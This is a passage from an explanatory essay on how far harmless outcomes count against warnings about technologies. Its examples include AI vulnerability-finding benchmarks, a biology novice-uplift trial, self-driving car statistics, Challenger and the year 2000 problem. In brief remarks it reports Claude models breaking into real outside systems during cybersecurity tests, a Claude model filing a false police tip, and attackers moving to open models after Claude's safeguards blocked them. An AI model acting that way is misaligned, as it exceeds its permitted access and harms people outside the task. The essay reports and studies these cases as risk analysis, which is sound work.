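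Later evidence about finding flaws has mostly favored the doubters. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), from August, tested models on a single type of flaw, which lets users reach other people's data. Mythos was right in 80% of its reports but found only 20 of the 144 real flaws and ranked 15th of 17 setups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 38%, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 found up to 24%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Mythos, because Semgrep could run it only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored its results by a different method. Another model's score varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the software around it. The low rank is therefore weak evidence about the model alone, but it would be hard to reconcile with a claim that only Mythos can find such flaws.

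### LeCun's five words and Fort's narrower claim

On April 9, two days after Anthropic's announcement, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun replied to a post from AISLE with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", NewsX reported. The Next Web notes that he had a rival product to promote, because his start-up had raised about $1 billion in March on the idea that large language models are a dead end.

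AISLE's test could not support such a broad dismissal, and Fort did not claim it did. He wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree", but that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive those abilities were. Fort also has an interest, since AISLE competes with Mythos, but his conclusion fits his evidence fairly well.

Others reported the test less precisely. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", but AISLE had tried two flaws, and only one small model had fully explained the harder one. The Decoder's headline said the myth of Claude Mythos was crumbling, although the article said Mythos might still be better at building attacks.

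In June, Fort made the bolder claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system matches Mythos at finding flaws and sometimes beats it. He expressly does not claim that it can match Mythos at writing exploits. He counts public credits, which are three each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and five to one for AISLE in an April release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The projects' maintainers confirmed the flaws, so the credits are good evidence that the flaws were real. They are weaker evidence about which system is better, because nobody knows how much time and money each side spent on each program, and many of Anthropic's findings were still secret.

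The doubters therefore established that an attacker looking for flaws did not need Mythos, so holding it back could not stop criminals from finding flaws with other models. But they did not show that holding it back was pointless, because a criminal also has to turn a flaw into an attack, and the evidence for Anthropic's warning is strongest for that step. Fort replies that defenders only need to find and repair flaws. That is a good reason for defenders not to wait for access to Mythos, but it does not justify giving attackers access too.

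Anthropic did not expect its advantage to last. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that models as capable as Mythos would probably be widely available within six to 12 months. Anthropic was mainly trying to gain time, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

LeCun also objected to the US government's decision in June to block foreigners from using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. He compared it to banning the printing press, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." No test could settle this objection, because someone could accept all of Anthropic's results and still agree with him.

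### Novices in a laboratory

Another common warning is that AI could help people with no training make biological weapons. Researchers test this by comparing how people perform related but safer work with and without AI, because giving a model to would-be attackers would be irresponsible.

An early attempt was a 2024 exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. This was mildly reassuring about the models of the time, but the exercise did not test whether the teams could carry out the laboratory work.

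By early 2025 the models were much better. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do anything new in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial run by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus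 from its known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's main measure was whether participants finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A doubter could quote these figures accurately and still mislead people, because so few participants finished that the result is very uncertain. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

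The more detailed results point towards some benefit. When growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Overall, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit very unlikely, for these people with these models.

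*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits from AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. The difference between these tasks and laboratory work resembles the difference between explaining a software flaw and building an attack. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, possibly because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

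The trial was easier than a real attack because the laboratory was already fully equipped and nobody had to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might use AI more skillfully than the participants, who had four hours of training and 40% of whom never showed the models a picture of their work. Newer models may also help more, since the ones tested were more than a year old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

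### Who was exposed to these tests

The biology trial carried some danger, but the people who faced it were all adults who had consented in writing and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked. An ethics board approved the plan, and everyone had safety training. The virus was a stand-in that carried a fluorescent protein and is not known to cause disease. Participants could use the unfiltered models only during sessions, on the study's devices.

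The trial posed a small risk to outsiders because it gave 153 people practice in skills that somebody could misuse, and its results could help an attacker choose methods. An advisory board that included experts on biosecurity and national security weighed the risks of publishing before approving the paper, whereas Yannic Kilcher's 4chan project had no such review.

The security companies worked mainly with flaws that Anthropic had already described and software makers had fixed. Because these flaws were well known, the published analysis probably added little risk, though it might have helped someone attack a machine that hadn't been updated. When AISLE's scanner found a new and possibly serious flaw, the company reported it privately to FreeBSD's security team and withheld the details.

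AISLE did release the scanner, which criminals can use as well as defenders. Fort argued that software becomes safer when the people who maintain it have such tools. He may well be right, and the scanner is a short program that runs on models anyone can already use. Still, like Gokaslan and Cohen, he could have proved his point without releasing anything.

These tests could also have embarrassed the people running them. In Active Site's trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the actual result surprised them. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not quietly replace it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters also said beforehand that they would associate a fivefold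 benefit in a later trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

The security companies made no such commitment, and all three sell products that benefit from their conclusions. Readers can't know whether they left out other tests. But Vidoc published GPT-5.4's three failures on the OpenBSD flaw, and Fort published the 12 false alarms, though he could have ignored Brower.

Keeping a test contained can also be difficult. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. AISLE avoided that danger in its first test by giving its models no tools, but as a result the test gave no evidence about whether they could carry out an attack.

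## How much a harmless outcome proves

Some tests, unlike AISLE's first, could have caused the feared harm but didn't. Simple statistics can then show how much the outcome counts against the warning.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a technology does harm with the same probability r every time somebody uses it. The chance of n harmless trials in a row is then (1 − r)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate that remains possible, called the 95% upper bound:

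r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials all pass without harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per trial is very close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation has had no complications so far.

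| Harmless trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | meaningless |
| 2 | 78% | meaningless |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A single harmless trial therefore rules out only a technology that causes harm nearly every time. The three runs in which Tesla owners drove at their own children with the disputed software are consistent with any failure rate up to 63%. Stricker's nine cholera experiments without a death are consistent with a death rate as high as 28%, so Löffler had good reason to expect deaths if more professors joined in.

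The same formula works in reverse for demonstrations meant to show a danger. A Tesla hit the Dawn Project's mannequin in all eight runs, which ruled out any failure rate below 69% under those conditions. Eight runs without a hit would have been only weak evidence that the car was safe.

People can easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate. A surgeon with no complications in ten operations has an upper bound of 26%, while a colleague with five complications in 100 has an observed rate of 5%. These figures don't show that the first surgeon is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against this kind of comparison and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

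### Driving 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

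That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars killed people about as often as human drivers do, measuring their death rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles. Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to study. The same fleet could show that it matched the human rate of reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without one, which would take about a month.

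Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence. A larger fleet would accumulate test miles faster, but it would also expose more people each day to whatever the true risk was.

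The 275-million-mile test is also very strict. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would cause an average of three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of causing none. Doubters can fairly point out that a car that fails this test may still be acceptable.

### How far a belief should move

The upper bound shows how demanding a test was, but not how probable the danger claim is after it. That depends partly on how probable the claim was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is easiest to use with odds:

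odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing no harm if the danger claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing no harm if the rival claim is true. Suppose the danger claim is that each trial does harm 1% of the time, and the rival claim is that it never does. One harmless trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so someone who gave the danger claim a 50% chance should lower that to 49.7%. After 100 harmless trials, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability of the danger claim falls to 27%. Lowering it to 5% takes nearly 300 harmless trials.

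These figures assume that people would notice any harm that occurred. If they would notice only a fifth of cases, they would see harm in just 0.2% of trials even if the danger claim is true, and 100 trials without visible harm would leave belief in the claim at 45%.

This calculation can also favor the doubter. If a critic gives 90% odds that a release will cause visible harm within a year and the year passes without any, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, which lowers a 50% belief in the critic's warning to 9%. The critic's excuses should carry little weight without separate evidence that people missed the harm.

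How strongly a harmless outcome supports the doubter depends on how bold the warning was. If the critic had given only a 10% chance of harm within the year, the same quiet year would lower belief in the warning from 50% to 47%. The starting belief also matters. Someone who was 99% sure of the bolder claim should still be 91% sure after the quiet year, so two reasonable people can see the same outcome and still disagree.

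### Confidence that comes from before the test

A developer usually knows something about a system before its first public trial, from simulations or design checks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an assessor should use such knowledge openly, especially when nobody has seen a failure yet. The paper holds that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations.

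A developer can easily exaggerate this starting confidence. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to limit the problem. An assessor states only what he can defend, for example that he is 90% sure the failure rate is below some target, then works out the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that statement and the test results. In the simplest case, he assigns the remaining 10% to a system that is barely too dangerous to accept, because that is the unacceptable system most likely to pass the tests.

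Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. Most of the argument should therefore be about whether the 90% was justified, and more driving would settle that very slowly.

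*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much more safe operation an assessor can expect from a system, given its record, if he wants to be 95% confident that there will be no mishap. To expect as much again as there has already been, he must have started out 82% sure that the system had no dangerous design faults at all. To expect five times as much, he must have started out 92% sure. A hundred times as much requires 95%, so in that case the record has added almost nothing. An assessor who started out 50% sure can expect only a fifth as much again, which after 300 harmless trials would be another 60.

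These are amounts of use, so they are reached sooner when use is growing. Suppose an assessor's starting confidence justifies relying on a technology for five times its past use. If the number of cars stays the same, one safe year supports five more. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, one safe year supports about a year and a half more. Software can spread much faster than cars. If use of an AI model doubled every three months, a safe record of any length would support less than eight more months.

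Airliners show how gradual expansion can work. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might number only about a thousand, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. A thousand flights cannot support confidence in millions more, but together with good evidence about the design, they can support confidence in six months of flying by a small fleet. The record from those months then helps support confidence in the next six.

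This somewhat resembles refutation by deployment, but the airline has strong reasons to expect safety before it carries any passengers, and it expands only as far as its record justifies. Experts' initial confidence can still be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it.

### Trials that are too much alike

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. Three hundred drives towards the same tall boy on the same sunny afternoon are not independent. If the cameras detect him once, they will probably detect him every time. If the software fails only with toddlers in fog, none of the 300 drives could have revealed the fault. For the same reason, a million people asking a chatbot for recipes provide very little evidence about how it would respond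 to someone planning a poisoning.

The arithmetic also holds only if conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no further test miles. If he is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if he is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original one because he started with strong confidence in the car's safety in the first city and has less confidence about the second.

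*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a car that has completed 200 safe runs in new conditions, which gives 84% confidence that it meets the standard there. Adding a thousand safe runs in the old conditions raises that confidence to only about 90%, and further runs there eventually stop helping. Fine-tuning an open-weight model or connecting it to new tools similarly changes its conditions, so earlier harmless results are limited evidence that it is still safe.

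Sometimes a harmless trial makes the next one more dangerous. Suppose a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or none, and nobody spins the cylinder between pulls of the trigger. After one harmless pull, the chance that the gun is loaded falls from 50% to 45%. But the chance that the next pull will fire it rises from 8.3% to 9.1%, because fewer chambers remain that could hold the bullet. Poisons that build up in the body, such as lead, are dangerous in a similar way.

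### Two months before anyone noticed

Some harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose that, if a warning is true, there is a 90% chance of eventual harm, but only a quarter of such harm would show within the first year. The chance of seeing no harm that year would then be 77.5% even if the warning is true, so someone who thought the warning 50% likely to be true should lower that estimate only to 44%. Yannic Kilcher asked his critics for evidence of harm after only three days, when such an estimate should hardly have changed.

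Harm can also happen quickly without anyone noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, which may be why nobody at the police department raised the alarm.

A reviewer who checked the model's record in August would have found no problems from July. This happened even though the developer could examine its own model's activity, which nobody can routinely do with open weights. People might notice a more serious harm sooner, but the police tip is a good reason not to treat a few weeks without reported harm as proof that none occurred.

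Even car accidents, which are hard to miss, often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite research suggesting that official figures leave out about a quarter of injuries and at least half of all crashes. If a new system's record comes from its maker and the human record comes from police reports, the comparison may unfairly favor either one.

A record can also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, and the second mistake is usually much worse. They found that if a log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

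When a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome does not show whether the braking was necessary. To find out, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The same is true when a company releases a model with safeguards and sees no harm. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may have been harmless without them, and a doubter who wants to remove them needs to know which.

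### Twenty-four good flights

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

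Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the formula above, that record was consistent with a loss rate of up to 12%. It was also only weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the first flight should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after the 24th.

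NASA had much better evidence than the number of safe flights. On several of them, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the booster rockets or eroded them, which the designers had not expected. Officials treated the safe return of those flights as a reason to accept the same problem again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

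On one space shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring seal to a third of the depth at which NASA officials believed it would fail, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman disagreed, writing that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred." He compared the seal to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load that the bridge should carry easily, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing.

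Feynman found a similar problem in how NASA judged the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Pettenkofer also defined failure narrowly when he decided that his diarrhea was not cholera.

Near misses were the best evidence available because they were much more common than disasters. Feynman argued that if the true risk was fairly high, a reasonable number of flights would reveal it through troubles and close calls, and they had. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, about one in every 68 missions, so the engineers' estimate was far closer than management's. Similarly, a demonstrator can learn more from how close a car came before it stopped, or how often the driver nearly took over, than from the fact that nobody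 got hurt.

### When one failure is too many

After n harmless trials, a failure rate of about 3/n is still plausible by the rule of three. At that rate, the next n trials would cause about three harmful events on average. This holds whether n is a hundred or a hundred million, so how much the remaining risk matters depends heavily on how bad each event would be.

Franklin Cadamuro's Tesla was driving at cardboard boxes, so three failures would only have damaged some boxes. But suppose that each use of a technology brings a benefit worth $1,000 and that one disaster would cost $10 billion. The technology is then worth using only if disasters happen less than once in ten million uses. Showing this from a clean record alone would take about 30 million uses, and if the technology were too dangerous, people would probably find out through a disaster.

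A short record of safe use provides almost no evidence against harms of this size, so doubters need a different kind of argument. They might show that the feared mechanism cannot work, or that something else would stop it. They can also test a smaller or safer version of the danger, as the Generating Board did with its pressure gauge.

### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

In the most extreme case, the harm would kill everyone who could have recorded it, so people can only ever observe that it has not happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record misleading. "Anthropic" refers to the conditions that observers need in order to exist, not to the AI company. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could have lived to discover.

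Their simplest model has one period of history and one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. The catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. For people who are alive afterwards, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the catastrophe happened:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the answer is one in 11, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times that, because most eruptions would have left no survivors to look back on them. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates of an event's probability based on the historical record if the event would certainly have wiped them out.

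In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the observed frequency of eruptions is a good guide to the true rate, provided the record is long enough. Thomas accepts that if eruptions are common, survivors will find fewer of them in their past than the true rate would suggest. But if deadly eruptions are common, there will probably be no survivors, so a long history of survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out.

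Suppose that eruptions occur at a rate of either one in two or one in 11 per period, and that each has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Humanity has survived 11 periods and finds traces of one eruption. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times more likely under the lower rate. Given survival, finding one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely under the higher rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. Together, the two findings favor the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The ratio would be exactly the same for someone who tossed a coin 11 times, got one head, and wanted to know whether the chance of heads was one in two or one in 11.

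Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the earth from a safe distance. Only Jill could have seen humanity die out, but she and a person on earth have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion. The main remaining dispute is about what people can infer from their own existence. On some views, learning who you are is evidence that the world contains fewer people, which would change the calculation. Thomas expects disagreement here but thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many observers there are.

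Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it does little to support the claim that AI must be safe because humanity has survived every release so far. Even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, surviving 20 releases would rule out only a risk of extinction above 14% per release, and only if each model were about as dangerous as the last. Newer models are more capable, so the early releases are especially weak evidence about the later ones.

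A more familiar kind of selection affects public demonstrations. Thomas describes a man who looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because he chose only people who were still alive. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been impressive. Viewers of a safety video usually cannot tell whether the runs they see were selected for their outcome, because a person who films ten runs can choose to upload only those that went well.

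## The argument that earlier warnings did not come true

Just as a person filming test runs can upload only the good ones, a speaker can list only the old warnings that came to nothing. As an argument about AI, this usually has four steps:

1. People warned that an earlier technology would do great harm.
2. Other people released it anyway.
3. The harm did not come.
4. So present warnings about AI deserve little weight.

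Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in June 2023 at a Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens human survival. He said that Socrates had opposed writing because it would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once thought passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour. When his opponent Yoshua Bengio said that AI was different because it might design better versions of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers 50 years earlier. In an essay that month, the investor Marc Andreessen used fire as an example. He thought the myth of Prometheus had taught people to fear their own inventions and overlook the much larger benefits.

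The argument works well against critics whose only point is that AI is new and powerful, because trains were too, but badly against critics who describe a specific way AI could do harm. For example, the safety of trains has no bearing on whether a model can help somebody write malicious software.

A narrower version of the argument is that developers keep releasing AI models that someone has called dangerous, and no catastrophe has followed. The usual example is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for most of 2019. This is a better argument than LeCun's because the technology is similar and some of the same people are giving the warnings. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later helped found Anthropic.

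### Coffee and halibut

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he keeps hearing this argument, most recently from someone who pointed out that people had once worried about coffee. He compares it to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. Alexander is puzzled that intelligent people find the argument convincing, and he considers several explanations.

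Perhaps the speaker mentions coffee to remind the audience of many other false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games. But people can just as easily recall dangers that were ignored for too long, such as tobacco, OxyContin and lead in gasoline. The reminder supports the speaker's argument only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has shown this.

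The warning about coffee may instead be one piece of evidence among many, in which case it matters how the speaker found it. Suppose the speaker picks six false alarms from a list of 1,000 past warnings. Anyone looking for six could find them whether the list contained 50 false alarms or 950, so the examples are almost no evidence of how common false alarms are. Six warnings drawn at random that all turned out to be false alarms would be fairly good evidence, because that would happen only about once in 64 tries if half the warnings were true.

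LeCun's list also leaves out technologies that people gave up. Hydrogen airships rarely appear on such lists, because the people who called them dangerous were right and airlines switched to airplanes. Some warnings usually cited as false alarms came true, though whether the outcomes were harmful depends on whose side one takes. The Church feared that printing would make it lose control over doctrine, and within about 70 years Luther's pamphlets had helped to bring that about in much of northern Europe. Alexander notes that kings feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and he thinks coffee houses did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

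Alexander found the same mistake among people who worry about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. This shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but they are right when they say it about perpetual motion.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a minor or nonexistent risk, and classified only four as false alarms under its own definition. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria were questionable and that many highly uncertain risks had been labeled as real. If Cox is right, many of the 88 should be counted as neither false alarms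 nor real risks. Even if he is wrong, the count covers only cases that somebody had already called false alarms, so it cannot show what share of all warnings come true.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that most cases in the European Environment Agency's reports on early warnings involve the opposite mistake, in which nobody acted on a warning. But the agency was looking for lessons from warnings that people had heeded too late, so its sample is hardly fairer than LeCun's.

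Even a reliable count of past cases would not settle how risky AI is, because the answer depends on which cases are counted. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines one person saying that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity. Another replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor about a dozen times, and that the ancestor died out every time. The first comparison suggests almost no risk from AI, and the second suggests near-certain extinction. Choosing between them requires arguing about which group AI resembles more, and therefore about AI itself.

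### Keeping score on forecasters

A better version of the argument concerns the track record of the people who give the warnings. If a forecaster has warned of ten harms by certain dates and none happened by then, listeners should trust the eleventh warning less. How much less depends on how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gave each harm only a 10% chance would have a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen, so that record would not discredit them.

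A fair score of a person's forecasts counts all those that have come due, including the unremarkable ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so that forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043. Proposals for new rules don't count as forecasts. Someone may want strict rules for large models while thinking the chance of disaster is 1%, and a year without a disaster would do little to refute that estimate.

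By this standard, the well-known example of GPT-2 is weaker than it seems. OpenAI's warning gave no probability or date. Nine months later, in November 2019, the company reported that it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI released the full model only on the day of the report, so the finding covered smaller, weaker versions, two of which had been out for less than six months.

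In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher's bots wrote over a tenth of a day's posts on a 4chan board, a clear case of a language model flooding a forum. The bots ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model about four times the size of GPT-2. Eric Zelikman had warned of such floods in 2019. He was right about the kind of harm, but the harm took three years to appear and was small.

Warnings about open image models came true much faster. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's weights became public, the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials that people were already using it to make violent images and pornography, some of it showing real people. A year later the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, found 20,254 AI-made images that users had posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 criminal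 under British law. The charity found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain some of that increase, but surely not most of it. An argument that cites GPT-2 to show that warnings about open models are unfounded is incomplete without these figures.

AI-assisted hacking developed more slowly. Early in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Sabin (2026) reports in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* that by September 2026, Google and Anthropic were describing hackers, some working for governments, who used groups of agents to automate attacks. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that in a number of cases attackers had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

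Clark considered his own side's record in a 2024 essay on GPT-2, which Willison quotes. He thinks the forecast harms will eventually happen if the forecasts rest on a good understanding of the technology. But he admits to "a poor record" on their timing, scale and severity. He compares this to an investor being right about the market but running out of money before it moves. He calls it a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now.

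Clark's defense has a weakness, because a forecaster who can always ask for more time can never be proved wrong. His policy advice is better. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, he recommends a few measures that would be useful in any future, rather than betting confidently on one. He also warns that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. He still supports the GPT-2 paper's call for governments to monitor more systematically how AI spreads and affects society. Such monitoring would also help people who doubt the warnings, because someone has to look for harm before they can say there is none.

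### When a warning prevents the harm

Sometimes people prevent the harm by acting on the warning. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could have treated 2000 as 1900. Some people feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail at midnight on New Year's Eve 1999. After people acted on the warnings, very little went wrong, but the year 2000 problem became a standard example of a false alarm.

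By New Year 2000, programmers had been repairing old software for years, and governments and companies had spent billions on the work. Russia and the United States had also worked together to keep a glitch in either country's missile warning system from starting a nuclear war. The serious warning was that systems would fail if nobody repaired them. People did repair them, so the quiet New Year was mainly evidence that the repairs had worked.

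Skeptics reply that Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less repair work and had only slightly more trouble. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes close to showing what would have happened without the repairs. Defenders answer that some of these countries depended less on old computers, and that all of them used foreign software that its makers had already fixed. Both sides are probably partly right, since the fault was real and some of the money was wasted.

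Before the New Year, people could test whether a particular system would fail. A bank, for example, could set the clock forward on a copy of its software. A failure in the copy was good evidence of the danger and did not harm the bank's customers.

A forecaster who says that a warning prevented harm should show what people did differently and why it helped. That would be hard for OpenAI to do for GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of the full model in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no serious harm came to light. As with Italy in 2000, the absence of known harm suggests that the precaution, in this case OpenAI's delay, made little difference in those months.

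### Robert Kehoe's rule

Doubters often say that restrictions should wait until somebody proves harm. Leaded gasoline is a well-documented example of what can follow from waiting. Soon after the refinery deaths of 1924, Thomas Midgley cited the product's wide use as evidence of its safety. He told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had used the diluted product for over a year and "no ill effects thus far have been reported" (quoted in Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*).

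The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired to study hazards at the lead plants, said there that the company would stop distributing the product "from that moment" if anybody showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away something so useful on the basis of opinions.

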